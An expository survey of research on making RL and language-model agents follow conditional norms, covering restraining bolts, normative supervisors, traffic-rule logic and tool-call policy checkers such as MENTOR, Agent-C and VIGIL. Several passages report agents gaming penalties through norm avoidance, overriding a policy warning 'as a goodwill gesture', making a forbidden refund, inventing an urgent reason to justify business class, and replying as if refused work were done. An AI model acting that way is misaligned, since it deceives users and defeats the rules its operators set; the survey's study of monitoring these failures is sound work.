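The original restraining bolts rewarded agents for satisfying a formula. But a conditional norm counts as satisfied even when it isn't in force, so an agent rewarded for compliance could prolong its run just to collect more reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalize violations instead in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*.

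Their formulas therefore describe violations. Let β be the activation condition, α what the norm requires, and δ the end point or deadline:

- Maintenance obligation: ◊(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)). The norm starts, and α fails before the end point.
- Achievement obligation: ◊(β ∧ (¬α U δ)). The norm starts, and the deadline arrives before α.

The first formula fits the ban on proceeding. The second fits the duty to stop, with "the car reaches the bus" as δ, but it would also count a violation if the lights had gone off before the car reached the bus, which ends the duty. Replacing ¬α with "¬α and the red lights are on" fixes this.

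After a violation, the automaton must be able to detect another. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so the agent can violate the norm again at the next step. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how the formula is worded. If the ban forbids "moving" instead of "setting off", a car that leaves early loses points every second until the ban ends.

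Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan prove in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that a policy that is optimal for every norm's penalty also minimizes the discounted number of violations of each norm. Such a policy may not exist if obeying one norm means breaking another, so they rank conflicting norms. Because later violations are discounted, the agent may also prefer to postpone them. If each step reduces the weight of what follows by 1%, a violation 100 steps away counts only 37% as much as one now.

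### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, leave the rewards alone and put a DDL prover between a trained agent and its actions. At each step:

1. The supervisor translates the scene and the available actions into logical statements.
2. The prover, SPINdle, derives which actions the norms forbid or require.
3. The supervisor removes the unlawful actions, and the agent picks its favorite from the rest.

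Sometimes every action violates some norm. The supervisor then assumes in turn that each action is obligatory, and counts how many norms apply and how many are defeated. It recommends the action with the best difference between the two counts. This "lesser evil" score gives every norm equal weight, so breaking one rule against hitting pedestrians could score better than breaking two rules about lane markings.

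The test used the video game Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts. The player can eat ghosts, for 200 points each, only for a short time after swallowing a power pellet, so the ban matters only then. Over 100 games, an agent trained to hunt ghosts ate 1.7 per game without the supervisor and none with it. With the supervisor, the agent's average score fell from 1,504 to 1,212, but its win rate rose from 87% to 92%. The supervisor received the exact position and condition of every ghost from the game.

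When the norm protected only blue ghosts, the agent still ate about one blue ghost in 100 games. One cause was a move in which Pac-Man swallowed a power pellet and a blue ghost at once. The ghost was not yet edible when the agent chose the move, so the supervisor did not forbid it. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that kept Pac-Man away from four risky spots when a ghost was near. The agent then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games, but its win rate fell from 94% to 87%.

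### Blocking an action and compelling one

A filter like this can force a single step by removing every alternative. It cannot make an agent achieve something that takes several steps, because it does not choose a plan. Suppose a car approaches a stopped school bus at 50 km/h and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 24 meters to stop. A filter that checks only the current step allows the car to keep its speed at 40 meters, since that violates nothing yet, but by 20 meters the car can no longer stop in time and no action complies.

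*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* offers one remedy.

The planning agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) pursue rewards until an obligation's precondition comes true, then make fulfilling the obligation their goal. Before then, they ignore the burden of future obligations, so they have no reason to avoid triggering one. But they also don't prepare for obligations, and may miss a short deadline.

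Neufeld points out that filters can also act too late. If a road runs through private land, a filter stops the car at the boundary and makes it turn back, although a better route would have avoided the land from the start. Neufeld therefore also used the prover during training. Whenever it could prove that the agent's action was forbidden, the agent lost a fixed number of points. The test used a 5 × 3 Pac-Man grid with one ghost, 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games.

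| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Using the supervisor alone made the agent play poorly, probably because the agent had learned to rely on moves that the supervisor then blocked. With penalties alone, the agent learned a better strategy, but one-sixth of the violations remained. Combining the supervisor with penalties nearly eliminated violations and produced the best score.

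The penalties handle fallback duties badly. If an agent ought to do a, or b if it fails to do a, it loses as many points for doing b as for doing neither, so it has no incentive to make amends. Exceptions can also fail. In a larger maze, Neufeld gave the agent permission to eat blue ghosts, but it kept avoiding them because its inputs included the number of nearby ghosts but not their color. With a separate input for each color, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

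### Deadlines and fallback duties

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, combined restraining bolts with neural networks, which receive the automaton states as extra inputs. Their hardest test had three norms:

- Do not eat ghosts.
- Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. This norm takes priority over the first.
- After eating a ghost, stand still for one turn.

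The first two norms conflict, so the best possible result is exactly one ghost per game. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the agent came close:

| Average per game | Trained without norms | Trained with norms |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines missed | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Ghosts eaten | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Failures to stand still | 3.39 | 0.003 |

It also won 90% of its games, compared with 85% without norms. But the result depends heavily on the algorithm. When the researchers dropped the third norm, an agent using another standard algorithm, DQN, missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%.

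An earlier exact method for finding suitable penalties had needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms, so the researchers instead tried 100 settings for each set of norms and kept the best.

They also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents learned single norms and a ban with an exception, but training failed for the sets of norms that conflict. The penalty for missing the deadline arrives long after the moves that caused it, so the connection is hard to learn. The automaton did not have to interpret the images, because the researchers assumed a labeling function that correctly reports events such as "Pac-Man has eaten a blue ghost". Neufeld and colleagues warn that errors in these labels would cause undeserved penalties and let some violations go unpunished.

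### Avoiding the duty altogether

An agent can also avoid penalties by doing nothing. In the larger maze, one of Neufeld's learners gave compliance strict priority over winning and never left its starting position. The 2026 paper describes a car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. If the car can't collide with anything in the garage, strict priority keeps it there forever. The researchers therefore let a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a small decline on a major one.

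Other ways of avoiding a duty are harder to spot. A car could avoid the school-bus rule by taking a street without bus stops, which is harmless. It could also stay just far enough back not to count as "approaching", or cross to a separate roadway where the exception applies. All three avoid the penalty, so the learner has no reason to prefer the first. In the earlier earthquake scenario, the agent that skipped testing the water for poison also avoided a duty without penalty.

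In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this problem norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designer wanted. To test countermeasures, Alcaraz varies whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, and whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists. Some tests also include a second goal that the agent can reach only by passing through a state that defeats the norm. An agent that defeats a norm while pursuing another legitimate goal isn't necessarily gaming it.

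The thesis also presents a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO, in which advisers supervise a learning agent as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio. The advisers represent stakeholders, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, who may disagree. It works as follows:

1. Each norm has a graph of arguments about whether it applies, including exceptions and exceptions to those exceptions.
2. In each state, the program selects the arguments that the current facts support.
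3. A symbolic reasoner uses them to decide whether the agent has to respect the norm in that state.
4. The agent learns to complete its task while giving priority to the norms that apply.

The argument "a passenger needs a hospital" could cancel a ban on speeding, and "the road is icy" could reinstate it. Writing such arguments by hand takes a lot of work, so another algorithm extracts them from data. Alcaraz tested the learning agent in variants of Taxi, a simple simulated grid where a taxi carries passengers. The design makes exceptions easier to inspect than a learned penalty does, but it still needs correct facts about each state.

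### Traffic rules on real roads

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) checked temporal-logic rules against recordings of human drivers. Each rule has the form □(premise → conclusion), with the exceptions negated in the premise. For example, German drivers may not pass on the right unless they are in a diverging or acceleration lane, in dense traffic, or in a built-up area away from a motorway. The researchers had to set several thresholds themselves, such as at least eight vehicles within 20 meters for dense traffic.

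They applied the German rules to recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China:

| Rule | German recording | Chinese recording |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns when two lanes merge (the zipper merge) | About 1% of vehicles violated it | More than 2% |
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | Violated about 8% of the time | About 4% |
| Leave a safe distance behind when changing lanes | About one in four lane changes violated it | About one in four |

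The last row counts only the moments when a vehicle was changing lanes. Because this norm is rarely in force, averaging over the whole recording almost hides the violations. Compliance figures for norms that switch are therefore of little use unless they cover only the periods when the norm applies.

The percentages also depend on the chosen thresholds and don't measure how often a court would find a violation. Esterle and colleagues say legal experts still need to verify the analysis. If the figures are roughly right, though, an agent that simply imitated human drivers would learn to break some of these rules.

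*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys ways to build traffic rules into a car's planner. Some planners remove unlawful maneuvers from the list of options, so a no-passing zone disables overtaking. Others penalize violations, or check a finished plan before the car carries it out.

A rulebook ranks the rules and lets the planner break a lower one to satisfy a higher one. One version puts protecting pedestrians above traffic law, and traffic law above customs such as the zipper merge. In Germany the zipper merge is a legal duty, so the ranking has to change when a car enters the country. The software behind Waymo's December 2025 recall shows that a planner can correctly apply a ranking that is wrong. According to Manas and colleagues, most research still covers only part of the traffic code, such as the rules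 for highway driving.

### A robot arm that predicts its violations

A planner can catch violations earlier than a step-by-step filter if it predicts what its actions will do. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, combined DDL with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite side. The center cell is off-limits, but the permission to enter it can change during a run:

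1. A sign turns yellow, which obliges the arm to take the cube to a checkpoint.
2. If the cube has stayed out of the center, the sign turns green at the checkpoint, and the cube may enter the center.
3. If the cube has already been in the center, the sign turns red and the arm must stop moving.

At each step, the planner considers sequences of up to three pushes. The world model predicts where each push will leave the cube, and small programs called probes read the predicted position from the network. After the first push, the arm plans again. The researchers compared three agents over 400 runs each:

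| Agent | Treatment of a predicted violation | Reached the goal | Obeyed the center-cell rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Ignores it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | Adds a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Social | Discards the push | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The social agent responded to the change in the norm. When it could push the cube into the center, it did so 7.4% of the time while the center was forbidden and 53.5% of the time while the center was permitted. It reached the goal less often than the other agents, largely because a violation turned the sign red and froze the arm.

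Most of the social agent's violations came from perception errors. An otherwise identical agent that knew the exact positions obeyed the law in 93% of runs. The predictions were off by an average of 3.1 centimeters, in cells 13.3 centimeters wide. Adding a four-centimeter safety margin around the cube raised the social agent's compliance to 88.7%. Errors also triggered duties that did not apply. A fallback duty to leave the center arose 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there.

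The compliance figure also depends on what "in the center cell" means. The 65.5% comes from counting a violation whenever any part of the cube crosses the cell. For the same runs, compliance is 94.8% if only the cube's midpoint matters, and 97.8% if it matters only when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues did not notice how many readings were possible until they built the system.

In a second experiment, the law changed during the run. After the third step, the sign went back to white, and a new rule required the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the center at that moment. In 112 of these it had entered with a permission that the change revoked, so the arm was now in violation despite having done nothing wrong. Under the fallback duty, the arm moved the cube out of the center by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases, and 329 of the 400 runs ended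 with the cube back in its starting cell.

The simulation was easier than reality. The simulator changed the sign's color based on the cube's true position, so the sign was never wrong, and the cube could not rotate. Planning was also slow. Each push took 12.5 seconds to plan, in which time a car at 50 km/h would travel 174 meters. A legal decision took only about 17 milliseconds of that time.

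## Do language-model agents follow rules that switch?

Engineers gave the planning and learning agents their norms as rules or automata. A language-model agent usually receives them as text. A hotel might put its refund policy in the prompt, and the model then applies the policy while it writes to guests and issues tool calls, which are commands to outside software such as the booking system. Suppose the policy allows refunds until check-in, and afterwards only if the room is faulty. The agent can go wrong in three ways:

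| Source of error | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of state | The guest checked in twenty messages ago, but the agent refunds the booking as if they had not | A reliable record of past events |
| Misapplying an exception | The guest has checked in and the room is faulty, but the agent refuses a refund | Correct reasoning from the rule |
| Misreading the situation | The guest writes that they have left their bags at the desk, and the agent counts this as checking in | Better judgment of what the guest's words amount to |

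Each error leads to a wrong refund decision, so an overall score is not enough to identify which error to fix. Some experiments vary one source of error and hold the other two constant.

### Keeping track of a project

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) focused on task state in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* In their test conversations, a user gives the agent a procurement plan and then asks for its steps out of order. The requested step's status determines what the agent must do.

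| Status | Meaning | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| TODO | All prerequisites are complete and the step is not | Carry it out once |
| BLOCKED | A prerequisite is incomplete | Name the missing prerequisite |
| DONE | A receipt shows that the agent carried out the step | Confirm this, and repeat the step only if the user orders a redo |
| CANCELLED | The user has withdrawn the step | Decline |

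The duty to carry out a step therefore begins when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete, and ends with the receipt. The researchers count six types of error:

- **Re-execution:** the agent repeats a finished step without an order to redo it.
- **Superseded:** it carries out a cancelled step.
- **Premature:** it carries out a blocked step.
- **Unrequested:** it carries out a different step from the one requested.
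- **Omission:** it fails to carry out an eligible step.
- **Refused redo:** it declines to repeat a step although the user ordered a redo.

Each conversation has 44 turns and contains several traps. For example, the user twice mentions a finished step and supplies a new work-order number, but does not tell the agent to redo the step. Midway through, the user cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of others. The agent passes only if it makes no errors in the whole conversation.

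The model, the plan and the requests stay the same across four conditions:

1. **Transcript.** The agent has only the plan and the conversation so far.
2. **Checklist.** Every turn also includes an accurate list of all steps and their statuses.
3. **Directives.** A separate program tracks the plan and adds one instruction per turn, for example that the requested step is already done and the agent should not redo it.
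4. **Enforcement.** The agent receives the same directives, and the program also refuses any action that a step's status forbids.

These are the shares of conversations without an error, for plans with ten steps:

| Condition | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
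| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The score of 0.98 is weak evidence about the models, because a trivial program that carried out every request without checking the plan would score 0.99 behind the same gate. The gate blocks whatever the plan forbids, so the score mainly measures whether the gate's record is right.

The checklist scores poorly partly because of how executions are counted. The agent carries out a step by writing a line with the step's code and the work-order number, but it sometimes writes this line while declining the step, and the main scoring counts that as an execution. When such lines are not counted, the scores for Qwen3-235B without reasoning become 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. The order is unchanged, but most of the gap between the checklist and the directives disappears, and the difference between directives and enforcement is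 no longer statistically significant. With real tool calls instead of written lines, the scores for the four conditions were 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98, so the general pattern does not depend on the written format.

### Why an accurate checklist was not enough

Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 moments at which the user mentioned a finished step. Given only the transcript, Qwen3-235B repeated the step in 21% of replies. In 42 of the 52 repeats that the researchers examined, the model checked the step's prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead without mentioning that the step was done. It had checked the duty's activation condition but ignored its termination condition.

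Adding the checklist reduced the rate to 10%, and a directive reduced it to 1%. Erasing the model's own earlier booking from the conversation raised it to 79%, which suggests that the model relied more on its own past output than on a supplied list. Success rose to 0.70 when the agent kept its own status list, compared with 0.55 with the accurate checklist. Even so, the agent's list had already marked the step as done in 24 of 26 repeats.

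Reasoning before each reply removed much of the problem. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B passed 80% of the ten-step conversations from the transcript alone, and enforcement no longer had a significant advantage over directives. In 15-step plans with more prerequisites, a reasoning model scored 0.63 with the transcript and 0.88 with the checklist, so the checklist still helped when there was more to track.

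The wording of the plan also mattered. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, passed all 32 of its conversations with reasoning when the plan stated that each step happens only once, and 16 without that sentence. The sentence specifies when the duty ends. Without it, a model has some reason to treat a new request as a new order.

### When the gate has the wrong facts

Enforcement shifts the risk of error from the model to the program that tracks the plan. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted that program's record, success under enforcement fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with about 0.8 errors per conversation, and to 0.06 with about 6.5.

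The program also has to work out which step each request refers to. In the main tests, the requests used standard wordings and the program was almost always right. When another model reworded every request, the program still identified 97.6% of them correctly, which means it misread about one request in a 44-turn conversation. With the reworded requests, success fell from 0.92 to 0.58 under directives and from 1.00 to 0.78 under enforcement, while the transcript and checklist conditions did not change significantly. When the program misreads a request, it gives a wrong instruction without any sign of uncertainty, such as "already done" for a step that is still due, and an obedient agent follows it.

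Two other faults appeared with the smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B. After 70 of the gate's 86 refusals, the agent's reply to the user read as if the work had been completed. This stopped when the program reported the refusal in the same turn. In the version with real tools, when the user asked for a blocked step, the agent carried out the prerequisites without being asked and then took the step. Each action was permitted by status when it happened. Success rose from 0.88 to 0.96 once the gate also refused steps that the user had not requested.

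### An airline policy and a week of reminders

Two outside benchmarks show when enforcement is worth having. The first, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline with a written policy. For example, a passenger may cancel only if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class, or they have insurance. A language model turned the policy into 16 rules that forbid changes to bookings, and the program checked them against the airline's database. Qwen3-235B had the full policy in its prompt in all four conditions.

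| Condition | Share of tasks passed | Forbidden changes made in 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text only | 0.39 | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown | 0.52 | 4 |
| Warning that the agent could override by repeating the action | 0.49 | 8 |
| Enforcement | 0.54 | 0 |

All three additions helped, and the differences in success between them are within the margin of error. They differ more clearly in the number of forbidden changes. In one conversation with warnings, the simulated customer insisted that an employee had promised a cancellation, and the agent overrode the warning "as a goodwill gesture".

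The same gate barely helped Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. Only 3.5% of the model's conversations without the gate contained a violation that the gate could catch, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3.6-35B's remaining mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed.

PM-Bench, which Liu and Gabriel introduced in 2026, tests whether an agent remembers instructions until the right moment. It covers a simulated week with 80 steps and 81 scored tasks. Some tasks become due when a cue appears in a short description of the scene. Others depend on a clock or a status channel that the agent must check on its own initiative. The scores below are F1 values averaged over four runs.

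| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| List the agent writes itself | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist of pending tasks and their cues | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement of the program's judgment that a task is due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Enforcement only against tasks already done or cancelled | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Enforcement hurt the smaller model because the program used that same model to recognize cues, and it recognized only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate blocked about 21 actions per run, about 17 of which were correct. The difficulty here is identifying the situation, and when the gate gets it wrong, it blocks an agent that may have been right.

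The checklist did best, but it did not make the agent look for hidden cues. Qwen3-235B still missed all 15 tasks that depended on a status channel. Directives to check the clock reduced the share of missed tasks to 25%, the lowest for that model, but doubled its false alarms. All runs used the same simulated week, so the results may not carry over to other schedules. In the benchmark's own published runs, eight models scored between 0.42 and 0.79.

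An instruction can also persist for too long. In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 one-off instructions to Qwen3.6-35B, such as to use a certain supplier for the next booking, "just this once". With the instructions listed in the prompt, the model followed 87% of them again after they had expired. A program that activated each instruction once and removed its traces from the conversation reduced this to zero, although it recognized only 88% of the occasions when an instruction applied. When the program left the traces in place, the model followed 64% of the expired instructions. Removing an expired norm from the model's context may therefore be more effective than recording that it has ended.

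### Exceptions to exceptions

A model can know every fact and still apply the rule wrongly. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with an invented law on spacecraft crews. The model received the text of the law and a list of facts about each applicant, so it had nothing to remember and little to interpret. The law's rule on flight readiness has four layers:

- An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's license.
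- Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case.

Let q stand for "has 500 hours and a license", a for "is 60 or over", o for "the mission is orbital" and v for "has at least 1,000 hours". The applicant meets the rule exactly when this is true:

q ∨ (a ∧ ¬o) ∨ v

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 cases correctly. It wrongly rejected an applicant aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no license, who qualifies through v alone. It also wrongly rejected a 60-year-old with 999 hours and a license who applied for an orbital mission, and who loses the age exemption but doesn't need it because q is true. The model failed all ten reruns of each of the seven cases it had missed, so taking a majority vote over several answers would not have helped.

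A stronger prompt told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the prompt introduced 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. An instruction that makes a model more likely to apply exceptions can also make it apply them in cases they don't cover.

By April, Opus 4.6 scored 67 of 68 under the same name and with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each scored 68, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to unannounced updates. A change in their testing could also be responsible, since they had already corrected one result for a fault in their test software and withdrawn another they could not reproduce.

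They then wrote 20 harder cases about construction insurance. GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting got all 20 right, GPT-5.4 at its default setting and Sonnet 4.6 each got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. GPT-5.4 did no extended reasoning on these cases at its default setting, so a little reasoning may have been enough to fix its one error, but one case is too few to be sure.

The researchers work for Aethis, a company that sells a rule engine as an alternative to asking a language model. Their engine scored 100% on all of these tests, but the correct answers came from the same encoded rules that the engine runs. The score therefore shows that the engine applies its rules consistently, but not that those rules match the law.

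Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026), from two universities and Adobe, built 9,765 problems for *OpenExempt* about which possessions a bankrupt person may keep. An exemption might protect up to $4,450 of a car's value. Some exemptions can't be combined, and some can use what is left of another's allowance. Which state's law applies depends on where the person lived during the 730 days before filing, and some states don't allow the federal exemptions.

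The 13 models in the study performed much worse when a problem required longer chains of reasoning or contained distracting statements. This supports the idea that errors build up as conditions interact. The study does not test nested "unless" clauses, so it neither confirms nor refutes the result on spacecraft crews. By April 2026, the strongest models made almost no errors on that narrower task.

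### From a travel manual to checks on tool calls

Developers can take part of the work away from the model by compiling a written policy into a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe such a system and use a short manual for business trips as their example. Its rules are:

- **P1:** check the distance before making any booking.
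- **P2:** do not book a flight if the distance is under 500 km.
- **P3:** book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

The user's request also creates a duty to book the trip. For a journey from x to y, a language model translates the order of events into temporal logic:

- P1: ¬book(x, y) W checked(x, y). No booking takes place until the agent has checked the distance, or ever if it never checks.
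- P2: □(short(x, y) → □¬flight(x, y)). Once a check shows a short distance, flights are forbidden from then on.
- Duty to book: ◊booked(x, y). A booking must succeed before the task ends.

P3 concerns the details of a call, so it becomes a separate test that requires both conditions to hold if the class is "business". Suppose a user wants to fly from Toronto to Chicago in business class and gives no urgent reason.

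| Step | What the agent tries to do | Verdict | Norms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Blocked by P1 | All bookings are forbidden |
| 2 | Book a flight | Blocked by P1 | All bookings are forbidden |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allowed; the answer is 700 km | The ban on bookings ends |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Blocked by P3 | The duty to book is still open |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allowed | The duty to book ends |
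| 6 | Finish the task | Allowed | No duty is open |

The x and y create a separate norm instance for each route. Without them, the distance check for Chicago would also permit a booking to Montreal.

As with the filters on learning agents, blocking alone does not produce the required action. In the MENTOR experiments, agents with guards that only blocked calls often kept repeating the same forbidden call. MENTOR therefore adds advice to each refusal. At step 1, the advice is to check the distance first. MENTOR also stops the agent from finishing while a duty is open, up to a limit on the number of calls.

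Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), intervenes while the model is still writing a call. A solver checks whether the record, with that call added, could still continue in a way that complies with the policy. If not, the system rejects the call and the model generates another. Agent-C can also look up facts outside the conversation. For example, a shop's policy requires the agent to identify a customer before opening an order, and the formal version also requires that the order belong to that customer. Checking only the sequence of calls would let a customer identify themselves and then read someone else's order.

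*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives policy writers templates for rules. A "precedence" rule, such as P1, requires one event to happen before another. An "until" rule, such as the ban on proceeding past a school bus, forbids something between a trigger and a resolving event. A checker can tell whether a call breaks either kind of rule as soon as the agent proposes it.

Duties to act later are harder to monitor. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compile each policy into an automaton with three verdicts. "Fail" means the agent has irreversibly broken the policy. "Idle" means one of the policy's assumptions about the agent's surroundings has turned out false, for example that an authorization service supplies valid data. "Active" covers everything else. If every refund requires a later confirmation email, the verdict is "active"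 both before any refund and while the email is outstanding. It becomes "fail" only if the session ends without the email. An operator who wants to remind the agent in time therefore needs a separate record of open duties, such as the one MENTOR keeps.

### Compliance and task success

Kamath and colleagues used an earlier version of the airline benchmark and its retail counterpart to measure how often agents complied with the policy and how often they did so while also completing the customer's task.

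| Agent and setting | Complied, without → with Agent-C | Completed the task and complied, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |

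Compliance here means following the encoded rules, so a working checker should produce 100%. Task success is more informative, because an agent can comply perfectly by never making a forbidden change and still leave the customer without a ticket. The checks did not reduce the agents' task success, and they doubled it for the weakest model. But the strongest agents gained only a few points, and more than half of the airline tasks still failed.

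Agent-C's checks mattered more when simulated users tried to get around the rules. One user who had paid by card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund although its prompt forbade this. In such retail attempts, the model completed the harmful task 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it, though there were only 17 attempts per setting.

Using a second language model as the checker worked less well. For Qwen3-32B in the retail setting, a specialized judge model raised compliance from 38% to 77% but cut task success from 26% to 10%.

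Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on operating procedures, where an agent has to follow a manual from start to finish. A task counts as a success only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, so an agent that succeeded in 90% of independent attempts would score only 59%.

| Procedure | Agent | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR's written advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (from the benchmark MANTRA) | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% |
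| Operations (MANTRA) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 72% |
| Retail (MANTRA) | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
| Retail (MANTRA) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Bank (from the benchmark AgentOrca) | Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% |
| Bank (AgentOrca) | Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% |

The weaker agents again gained the most. These are small or open models, so the table doesn't show how the largest current models would do. Anand and colleagues left a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scoring ignores the details of tool calls. The scoring would accept a business-class booking where the manual required economy, if the agent booked at the right point.

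### Violations that a check on tool calls misses

A compiled policy handles two of the three sources of error well, because it keeps a reliable record and applies exceptions consistently. It is still vulnerable to the third, which is incorrect input facts.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs of agents using "skills", which are packaged instructions and tools. The system caught 69 of 72 runs with violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a judge with the whole record of each run, caught 48 of the 72 and raised 5 false alarms. The researchers selected runs governed by an enforceable policy, so the figures do not cover vague rules.

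VIGIL's errors came from mistranslated rules and hidden events. One skill restricted bulk calendar changes. The language model that compiled the policy dropped the word "bulk", so the checker flagged a violation when an agent moved a single appointment. In another run, an agent called a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without checking the archive first. Both actions happened inside the script, so the record contained only one harmless-looking call.

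A rule can also lose a condition when people formalize it by hand. The shop's policy in the Agent-C tests allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal version that Kamath and colleagues published accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name and does not itself check that the card already exists.

Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs that used skills published by companies and developers, and confirmed violations in 34. In one of these, instructions from the software company Databricks required the agent to stop if a program was missing or older than version 0.292. The agent ran the version check, did not get the required result, and carried on. This would have satisfied a rule that only required a version check beforehand, so the encoded condition has to be that the check succeeded.

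Anand and colleagues found that, without a shield, agents themselves often invented an urgent reason to justify booking business class. MENTOR has a separate language model extract the reason from the user's request, so the agent's claim has no effect. This protects the check only if that model extracts the reason correctly.
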